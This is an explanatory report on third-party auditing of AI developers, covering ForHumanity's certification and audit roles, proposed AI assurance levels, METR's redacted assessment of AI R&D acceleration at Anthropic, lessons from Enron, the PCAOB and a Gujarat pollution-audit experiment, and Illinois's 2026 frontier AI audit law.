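A ForHumanity certificate lasts 12 months unless the law sets another period. If the criteria change, the company has until its next annual audit to meet the new ones. It needs an updated certificate if the system's purpose or context changes significantly, and may need one after a takeover, a complaint or action by a regulator. For example, if the chatbot company earned a certificate next year and then added spoken conversations, it would need new tests, because nobody would know whether the chatbot recognised a crisis in speech.

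The company itself must keep monitoring the system. If it stops monitoring, misses its agreed thresholds or loses its evidence, the auditor may send a written warning that states the remedy she expects and a deadline. She may withdraw the certificate for any of these failures, or for fraud, a lost lawsuit about the system or a major change in how the company governs it.

These rules leave a lot to the auditor's discretion. The manual's section on withdrawal requires a letter to the company but doesn't mention telling the public, so a customer could go on relying on a certificate after it has been withdrawn. Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker listing each company's auditor and the auditor's latest conclusions. They also want findings to lapse automatically, but concede that nobody has agreed on which changes are material enough to trigger this. Companies update AI systems so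 often that a strict rule would constantly suspend certificates, but loosening it would let important changes through.

### Four levels of assurance

The chatbot company showed its auditor everything she asked for. A leading AI developer has more secrets and better reasons to keep them, so readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the company's safety, so a high-level audit could show with little doubt that a company's safeguards are very poor.

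| Level | Time | What the auditor can examine | What she takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, in several versions, with its filters on and off, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Several systems and some of their internal workings, samples of training logs, records of computing use and decisions, staff in several departments | That her samples are typical and the company isn't deceiving her | $1 million or more |
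| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, and any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tests of the hardware and surprise inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

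At AAL-1, an auditor might report that in three weeks she found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. She can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but she can't tell whether staff do what the company's documents say. Brundage and colleagues admit that some professions wouldn't call this work an audit.

At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks whether the company followed its own rules before a release. This can reveal carelessness or cherry-picked results, but not a model that the company trained in secret, because she sees only the company's records of its official work. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

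AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment, and AAL-4 to catch even a determined, well-funded cheat. AAL-4 is modeled on the verification of arms-control treaties, and its proponents suggest that it might one day support an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. One obstacle is making sure the audit is complete. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor has to account for the company's use of its computing hardware, which is technically hard, and needs logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Another obstacle is continuously monitoring systems that change all the time. A third is secrecy, because giving more people access to a model makes it more likely to leak. Software from OpenMined lets a developer and an outside evaluator run tests without revealing their secrets to each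 other, but Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried it only on small systems that weren't in public use. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

The paper calls the levels preliminary sketches. One weakness is that each level combines time, access and methods. A real audit may reach AAL-2 on one of these and only AAL-1 on another, and a company will naturally advertise the higher level. Audit reports should therefore state the audit's time, access and methods beside its level.

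### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

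The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested this arrangement. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the data covered unreleased models but that METR didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to internal systems.

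The length of METR's work, the interviews and the records of computing power seem to fit AAL-2. But METR relied heavily on data that Anthropic supplied, and AAL-2 auditors are supposed to base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather directly.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement, based on an index of test scores, was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

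These numbers would be hard for a pass-fail auditor to use. If a criterion required a company to act once its progress had doubled in speed, the estimate of 1.9 would fall just short, but the interval extends well above 2. Similarly, in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That answer is honest, but an auditor could not record it as either "met" or "not met". A drafter could avoid the problem by requiring the company to act unless it can show that the true figure is below the limit.

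The most useful result of METR's access may be that it exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private wording. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, and no outsider could have discovered this from the published report.

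#### What the redactions hid

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In response, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

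Readers can therefore examine the argument from test scores but cannot see much of the evidence that persuaded METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether progress will speed up further. He thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, but outside experts cannot examine it.

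The table of missing evidence still improves on silent redaction, and auditors should insist on one in the contract, but it doesn't show whether each redaction was necessary. The February report also relied on non-public evidence, and METR's review of it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes over redaction to arbitration or to a standards body. An arbitrator could read the full text and decide whether a passage would help a competitor or only embarrass the company.

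## Who may audit, who pays and who checks the auditors

METR took no money from Anthropic for its assessment, but it needs Anthropic's permission to examine the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators in this position may feel pressure to soften their findings, because developers take part voluntarily and can stop inviting them. A commercial auditor that depends on the developer's fee could lose that income as well as its access.

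### ForHumanity's six roles

ForHumanity tries to remove such conflicts by dividing the work among six parties. It borrowed the arrangement from accounting. Its *Infrastructure of Trust for AI* says that independence, certified practitioners and third-party rules built public trust in accounting.

| Role | Job | Conflict that the separation prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria writer | Drafts and updates the criteria, trains and certifies individual auditors | Auditors or companies writing rules they can easily meet |
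| Auditor | Decides, on the public's behalf, whether a company meets the criteria | A company passing itself |
| Pre-audit adviser | Helps a company prepare, in private | An auditor judging her own advice |
| Auditee | Runs its own controls and supplies the evidence | An auditor managing the system she examines |
| Accreditation body | Checks that audit firms are competent, and reviews the criteria writer | Auditors vouching for themselves |
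| Government | Approves the criteria and enforces the law | Private bodies deciding what the law requires |

An adviser works only for the company, promises no certificate and isn't liable if the company later fails. An auditor's contract also recognises the public as a user of the result, and she is liable if she falsely states that a company complies. This liability gives her a financial reason to be strict, but its strength depends on who can sue her and for how much, which contracts and courts would have to settle. It also deters a small audit firm less than a large one, because a firm can't lose more than it owns. If the company hides part of its system from the auditor, the company is responsible.

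A firm may both advise and audit, but not for the same client within 12 months. During that time, the auditor may not sell the client any other service. But a firm that writes the chatbot company's Crisis Test Set in January 2027 may audit the company in February 2028 and judge whether the test set it wrote is adequate. The ban would work better if it lasted as long as the company used anything the firm had designed.

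Two firms could also get round the rule by sending each other clients, since each would then have a reason to pass the companies the other had advised. ForHumanity forbids advisers and auditors to "regularly guide clients to each other excessively". Neither "regularly" nor "excessively" is defined by a number, so an auditor couldn't mark this requirement as met or not met. A limit on the share of clients an auditor accepts from any one adviser would be easy to check, though it might be hard to meet in a field with few firms.

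ForHumanity has a financial interest of its own. Anyone who earns money from its criteria needs a licence and owes it a fee, whether they audit, advise, teach or sell compliance software. ForHumanity uses the fees to maintain the criteria and train auditors. But it inspects the work of the audit firms that pay it, so disciplining a large one could reduce its income. It also gains whenever a government makes audits compulsory. Its licence terms are non-negotiable and the same for everyone, so a large firm cannot bargain for special treatment. Accounting has a cleaner arrangement, because under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 listed US companies pay a compulsory fee that supports both the PCAOB and FASB, and neither has to sell licences to auditors.

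### When the client chooses and pays

An auditor who reports a failure may lose next year's contract, and the people she has protected don't pay her. This can weaken audits even if her fee doesn't depend on the result, because the client can still hire someone else. Clients then move from strict auditors to lenient ones, even if no one offers a bribe. Price has a similar effect, because a company that only wants a certificate will choose the cheapest audit, and an auditor who skips half the tests can charge less.

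Reputation should discourage auditors from being lax, since a certificate from an auditor known to be lax is worth little. But outsiders usually learn that an auditor was lax only after something has gone wrong.

#### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron moved debts and losses into partnerships that it controlled but left off its balance sheet, and Arthur Andersen approved the accounts. Raji and colleagues report a widespread view that Andersen's audit and consulting fees, and its fear of losing a lucrative client, contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion.

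Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents as investigators closed in, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing. A valuable reputation evidently doesn't guarantee a strict audit. Andersen's reputation had been worth far more than Enron's fees, but for the partners who handled the account, losing the client was a more immediate danger than damaging the firm's name.

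#### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars auditors from selling their audit clients certain other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. A committee of independent directors now appoints the auditor, a job that managers often did before. The lead audit partner must hand over to another partner after five years. A firm can't audit a company whose finance chief worked for the firm on that company's audit within the past year. The Act also created the PCAOB, which registers and inspects audit firms and can fine them.

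The company still chooses and pays its auditor. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told Congress that companies should have to change audit firms periodically, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Congress required only the lead partner to rotate.

The evidence on rotating auditors is mixed. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that inspectors were more lenient towards companies they had inspected before. Another study found few benefits from changing the lead partner of a financial audit, although more companies corrected their past accounts in the two years after a change, which suggests that a new partner notices old errors. But a new auditor has to learn the business, which could take months at an AI developer.

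### How the PCAOB inspects audit firms

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. It selects most of the audits it reviews based on risk and some at random. Part I.A of its reports, which attracts the most attention, covers audits where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. As the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG, such a finding doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

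Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
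| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the profession, reports an average of 13 per cent across the 312 audits inspected at these six firms in 2025. Smaller firms tend to do worse. For all inspected firms, the PCAOB reported 39 per cent in 2024, down from 46 per cent in 2023. Because inspectors look for risky audits, none of these figures is an estimate for audits in general.

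Regulators elsewhere have not seen the same improvement. In a worldwide survey covered in Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, 35 per cent of inspected audits had at least one finding in 2025, up from 26 per cent in 2022. The survey may include findings that are less serious than those in Part I.A, so the trend is more informative than the level.

#### Did the auditors improve, or did the inspector soften?

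CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that random variation would produce the Big Four's fall from 20 to 8 per cent only about once in 14,000 times. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14 and 17 per cent. Ernst & Young attributes its own result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The blog post suggests that someone may have removed findings. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. An audit firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report, and the law keeps these challenges secret. In 2025 the reports on the Big Four all had the same date, but in 2026 their dates were spread over nine weeks, as one might expect if some firms had disputed their findings.

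This evidence is circumstantial, and the post admits that its argument builds one speculation on another. The penalties are inconclusive. JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* puts them at $17.6 million for auditing cases in 2025, half the 2024 total but above the five-year average. Inspectors may also have picked easier audits. An oversight body for AI could spare outsiders this guesswork by publishing how many draft findings it dropped and why, and by choosing enough audits at random to make results comparable from year to year.

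### Do companies shop for favourable opinions?

Opinion shopping means changing auditors, or threatening to, in order to get a better report. It is hard to detect because a company that gets a bad opinion, hires a new auditor and then gets a good one may have found a more lenient auditor or fixed its accounts. In *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (2000), the accounting researcher Clive Lennox predicted which opinion each of a set of British companies would have received if it had made the opposite decision about changing auditors. His model predicted that the companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often, so he concluded that opinion shopping works. This conclusion depends on how well the model predicts opinions that were never issued.

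Other fields offer more direct evidence. According to research cited by Raji and colleagues, car owners who can choose their inspector favour lenient ones, and stations that fail cars on emissions lose customers. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

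The prospect of selling a client other services can also bias an auditor. Raji and colleagues describe a study in which financial auditors did worse work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services later. But another study found that such opportunities didn't affect the quality of independent experts' reports on takeovers, so the danger may depend on the kind of work.

Nobody has yet measured opinion shopping among AI companies. Shopping for a lenient auditor should be easier for them than for a company choosing a financial auditor, because AI auditing has no agreed procedure that a lenient auditor would have to break.

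### The Gujarat experiment

Sarbanes-Oxley still let clients choose their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested the effect of removing that choice in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

#### A system with good rules and false reports

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends the results to the factory and the regulator. On paper, the system had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams and recertified them every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to audit.

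Even so, everyone involved told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about $480 for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile factory cost about $800. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

#### Four changes at once

The researchers took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to the audits. They randomly put 233 in the treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system. For the treatment group, they made four changes:

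1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeats earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned about $700.

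Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories in the control group, so the researchers could compare reports with measurements under both systems.

#### Effect on false reports

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories were within the legal limit for dust from their boilers, but repeat measurements found 59 per cent over it. Auditors had put 73 per cent of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, low enough to keep a factory out of trouble but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19 per cent of the repeat measurements fell in that range.

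Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29 in every 100 readings as within the limit. Under the new system, this fell to about 5 in 100. Some firms audited factories in both groups and reported more honestly under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting better people.

#### Effect on pollution

Six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread of the readings) lower in the treatment group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution did not clearly change. A few extremely dirty factories in the control group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if their highest readings are capped.

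Honest audits hardly changed the share of readings within the legal limits. The dirtiest factories made the reductions, probably because the regulator was much more likely to act against them. It issued a closure warning or disconnected the power supply for over 70 per cent of readings more than ten times the limit, but for less than 10 per cent of readings just above it.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, using rough figures for pollution damage.

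#### How far it applies to AI

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the treatment group got all of them. The accuracy bonus probably had an effect of its own, since reported pollution jumped when it began. Paying auditors more without checking their work would probably have achieved little, because they could have kept the extra money without reporting more accurately. Nobody has shown that the central pool works on its own, which an AI scheme that copied only the pool would have to assume.

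Repeat measurements would suit criteria such as the chatbot company's C2, if the company kept the tested version available. They suit matters of judgement less well, such as whether managers respect the safety team. Two auditors may honestly disagree about that, and a bonus for agreement would encourage each to guess what the other will write.

Frontier AI also has far fewer audits. An auditor in Gujarat who falsified ten reports, each with a 20 per cent chance of a repeat, would have had an 89 per cent chance that at least one of them was checked:

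$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

With two reports, the chance is only 36 per cent. An oversight body for frontier AI would therefore need to recheck part of every audit.

The sums of money differ too. A bonus of a few hundred dollars mattered to an auditor in Gujarat, but a leading AI developer can offer an auditor's staff jobs worth many times their salaries. Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a factory's electricity. If no regulator can act when an AI system fails an audit, the experiment suggests that accurate reports alone may not change much.

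### Remedies proposed for AI

#### Pooled fees and assigned auditors

Evaluators of frontier AI currently rely on philanthropy and payments from developers. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding: insurers, a funding pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or the businesses that use AI in high-risk work. They want progress on funding by the end of 2026 but don't recommend one source over another, because there is little evidence on how well each works.

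Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, since they pay when a risk turns out worse than expected. But the policy limit caps their losses. With a $100 million limit, a $10 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $100 million one, so insurers have little reason to pay to have the worst risks examined. A levy avoids this problem, but someone has to collect the money and set the fees, and fees set too low would lead auditors to skimp, as they did in Gujarat.

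Pooled fees don't remove the client's influence if the client still picks the auditor. Raji and colleagues therefore favour letting a regulator or accreditation body choose. A developer would then have to reveal its secrets to a firm it hadn't selected, and a firm drawn at random might lack the right skills. The assigning body could draw only from qualified firms and let a developer object to a firm over a conflict of interest, but not for being strict. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

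#### Cooling-off periods and limits on income

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an audit firm and a company it audits. Without one, an auditor might go easy on a future employer, or an engineer who became an auditor might judge her old team's work. Brundage and colleagues support waiting periods for moves in both directions. They concede that a long wait could exclude many of the few people who understand the newest models, and suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no such ties.

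They also want lead auditors to hold no shares directly in the company. Many experts have shares in developers that aren't listed on a stock exchange, and those shares are hard to sell.

In other fields, an audit firm's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. A firm that audits only frontier developers, each paying the same, would need at least seven of them to stay under 15 per cent and ten to keep to 10 per cent. Few firms could attract that many, so most auditors would have to take other work or the limit would have to be higher. Other work creates conflicts if it includes advising the same clients.

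#### Accreditation

Accreditation shows buyers that an audit firm has the necessary skills and procedures. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements in specialities such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. A scheme like this is needed because even the White House accord on AI doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor. The drawbacks are exams, fees and delay, and established firms may use the requirements to keep out new ones.

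Gujarat's auditors had the required degrees and certificates, yet they reported false readings. Accreditation can show that auditors are competent, but it gives them little reason to report what they find unless the accrediting body also checks their reports and can revoke their accreditation.

#### A PCAOB for AI

Brundage and colleagues want governments to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors". It would write standards for auditors, inspect their work, and fine or disqualify those who break the rules. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. The body could offer the higher-than-government salaries it would need to compete with AI companies for staff. To reduce the risk of capture, several governments would appoint its board, and many members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

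Such a body would take years to set up, and repeating an audit could cost nearly as much as the first one. The doubts about the PCAOB also suggest that careful rules may not be enough to protect the board, because whoever controls its budget and appointments can weaken it without changing its standards. Funding it from several countries would help, though governments that compete over AI may not agree on who should inspect their developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, in the meantime, companies, insurers and philanthropists pay for public reports on audit quality, including tests of whether two auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

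#### The Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, similarly said that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks on Fridays find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends.

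Six days after Amodei's proposal, an association of evaluation organisations published an open letter. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and asks for at least five things:

1. Evaluators are independent and control what they write. AI companies don't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
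2. Each company takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them disclose where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may redact only to protect certain interests, such as security and trade secrets, through a process with a time limit.
4. The company can't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
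5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, apart from customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

The fourth condition addresses METR's problem, because an evaluator with secure funding depends less on a developer's goodwill. But the letter doesn't specify where the money should come from. It also lets the company choose its evaluator, so a developer could meet all five conditions and still avoid the strictest organisation. Requiring several evaluators makes this harder, but it also takes up more of the few available experts and gives more people access to secrets.

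The fifth condition may even increase the risk of capture that Edwards describes, since people with a senior employee's access will spend much of their time with employees. Evaluators could rotate their staff, but each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems.

Some of the conditions would make good pass-fail criteria. For example, an auditor of the arrangement could check who owns the evaluator and whether its fee depends on the findings. "Meaningfully independent" and "reasonable protections" would need more precise wording. Many signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, which would gain business if companies adopted the letter. But these signatories also know best how developers obstruct evaluators, and the letter's limits on payment would restrict their income.

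### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time at specialist non-profits and government institutes evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but it is a government body and can't serve as every developer's private auditor.

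Chiodo believes that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. If he is right, a full audit of one large developer could occupy a large share of the field's auditors. Assigned auditors, several evaluators per company and repeat audits all draw on the same few people, so a law that required all of these at once would probably lead to hurried audits by beginners.

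Fear of lawsuits may further reduce the supply of auditors. A small non-profit that criticises a developer's product could face a claim far larger than its budget. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted methods, but they warn against protecting auditors so fully that nobody is liable for harm. Such full protection would also remove the incentive to be strict that ForHumanity's liability rule creates.

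Universities are the largest untapped source of auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose training graduate students and other researchers to work on audits part-time. Many of them will later want jobs at AI companies, which would create another form of conflict of interest.

The British government set out a plan for training and certifying auditors in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). It judged that certifying or registering individual professionals was the most promising first step, and that accrediting whole firms was premature while technical standards were immature. It planned to bring together professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills an AI auditor needs, which could later become the basis for certification. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Starting with individuals makes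 sense because the quality of a firm's work is limited by the quality of its staff. But auditors can ignore a voluntary code, and the plan lets clients choose and pay their auditors.

### Power's objection

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that when the public distrusts a company, an audit requires it to trust the auditor instead, usually without being able to check the auditor's work. If the public distrusts the auditor too, it needs an inspector of auditors, and then someone to check the inspector. Power added that auditors tend to examine an organisation's systems of control rather than its work, and that organisations rearrange themselves to be easy to audit. Audits can therefore reassure everyone even when they uncover little.

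The history of financial auditing fits this account well. Investors relied on Arthur Andersen's audits because they couldn't check Enron's books themselves. After Andersen failed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the auditors, and critics now ask whether anyone is checking the PCAOB. The layers of oversight proposed for AI could repeat this pattern.

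One reply is that moving trust can still be useful if the newly trusted party has less reason to lie or is easier to check. A few audit firms are easier to inspect than thousands of companies. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors subject to PCAOB inspection did better work than those the PCAOB wasn't allowed to inspect, who mostly audited foreign companies. In Gujarat, auditors became far more honest when engineering colleges rechecked only a fifth of their readings. The colleges needed some trust too, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if the scheme had lasted longer.

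The chain of inspectors can also end with evidence that none of them controls. For example, someone else can test a factory's waste water after the inspector has left. If an auditor passes the chatbot company but clinicians keep seeing patients whom the chatbot ignored in a crisis, outsiders can learn that the audit was wrong without trusting anyone who took part in it. An auditor of AI systems can make this easier by depositing her transcripts and the tested version of the model with a third party, so that others can repeat her work.

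This reply is weakest for rare disasters. A developer might guard its models poorly for years before anyone tried to steal one, and until then outsiders could not tell a careless audit from a careful one. For such risks, Power's objection still largely holds, and the public has to rely on the auditor's incentives and on whoever rechecks her work.

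## Laws, standards and contracts that call for AI audits

A developer may hire an auditor because a law requires it, because it has promised a government that it will, or because a customer or insurer insists. These arrangements differ so much that the word "audit" explains little by itself. Five questions bring out the differences:

1. What does the auditor examine?
2. Which criteria does she apply?
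3. Who may do the work?
4. What findings can she reach?
5. What happens to a company that fails?

New York's law on hiring tools leaves the last two unanswered. Several of the newer schemes have gaps in other places.

### Illinois

Illinois became the first American state to require yearly outside audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026), the duty to hire an auditor begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first becomes large enough for the duty to apply, whichever is later.

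The duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Both numbers are fairly easy to check, so a developer has much less room than a New York employer to decide that the law doesn't cover it. But a start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train a very capable model without needing an audit, because the financial test is based on revenue rather than spending.

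The auditor examines the company, not a particular model. She checks whether it met its duties under the Act and assesses its internal controls. The main duty is to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, which safeguards it then applies and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

Some of the resulting criteria are easy to mark as met or not met. For example, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons. The harder criteria come from the framework, which the developer writes. Suppose one developer promises to run a named biology test on every release and to stop if the model scores above 60 per cent, while a rival promises only "appropriate testing". An auditor can easily catch the first developer breaking its promise but will struggle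 to catch the second, so the law gives developers a reason to write vaguely.

The Act also covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain attacks or crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The definition would therefore not cover a chatbot that responded badly to thousands of suicidal users in separate conversations.

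The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain where it has not. "Substantially" plays a role similar to materiality in a financial audit, but the Act doesn't define it with a number or a test. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but not yet for frontier AI. Two auditors could therefore disagree about both how much evidence they need and what it shows.

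The rules on independence and access are more concrete. The engrossed version (a late draft) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid note-taking. The lead auditor must sign the results.

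Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer decides what to redact, but only for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why. In the engrossed text, the state also receives the redacted copy, so it may be no better able than the public to judge whether a redaction was necessary.

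A bad audit doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit or fails to publish the report, and under the engrossed text can also sue one that doesn't follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Publicity and lawsuits may worry developers more than the fines. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), an audit report can become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in court.

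### Other states

California and New York also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but Cooley confirms that neither state's frontier AI law requires an audit. Outside frontier AI, South Carolina's law on the design of online services for children provides for third-party audits.

In 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", the American term for private bodies that would check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license such organisations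 and to recommend a bill. The Transparency Coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on some of them, which is a reason to discount its optimism about them somewhat.

Each of the three states has built a different part of the system. Illinois requires audits but has no register of auditors. California will have a register and perhaps standards, but it doesn't require frontier developers to hire a registered auditor. An auditor registered in California could use criteria written by that state's working groups for audits in Illinois, but she wouldn't be required to.

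### Proposals in Congress

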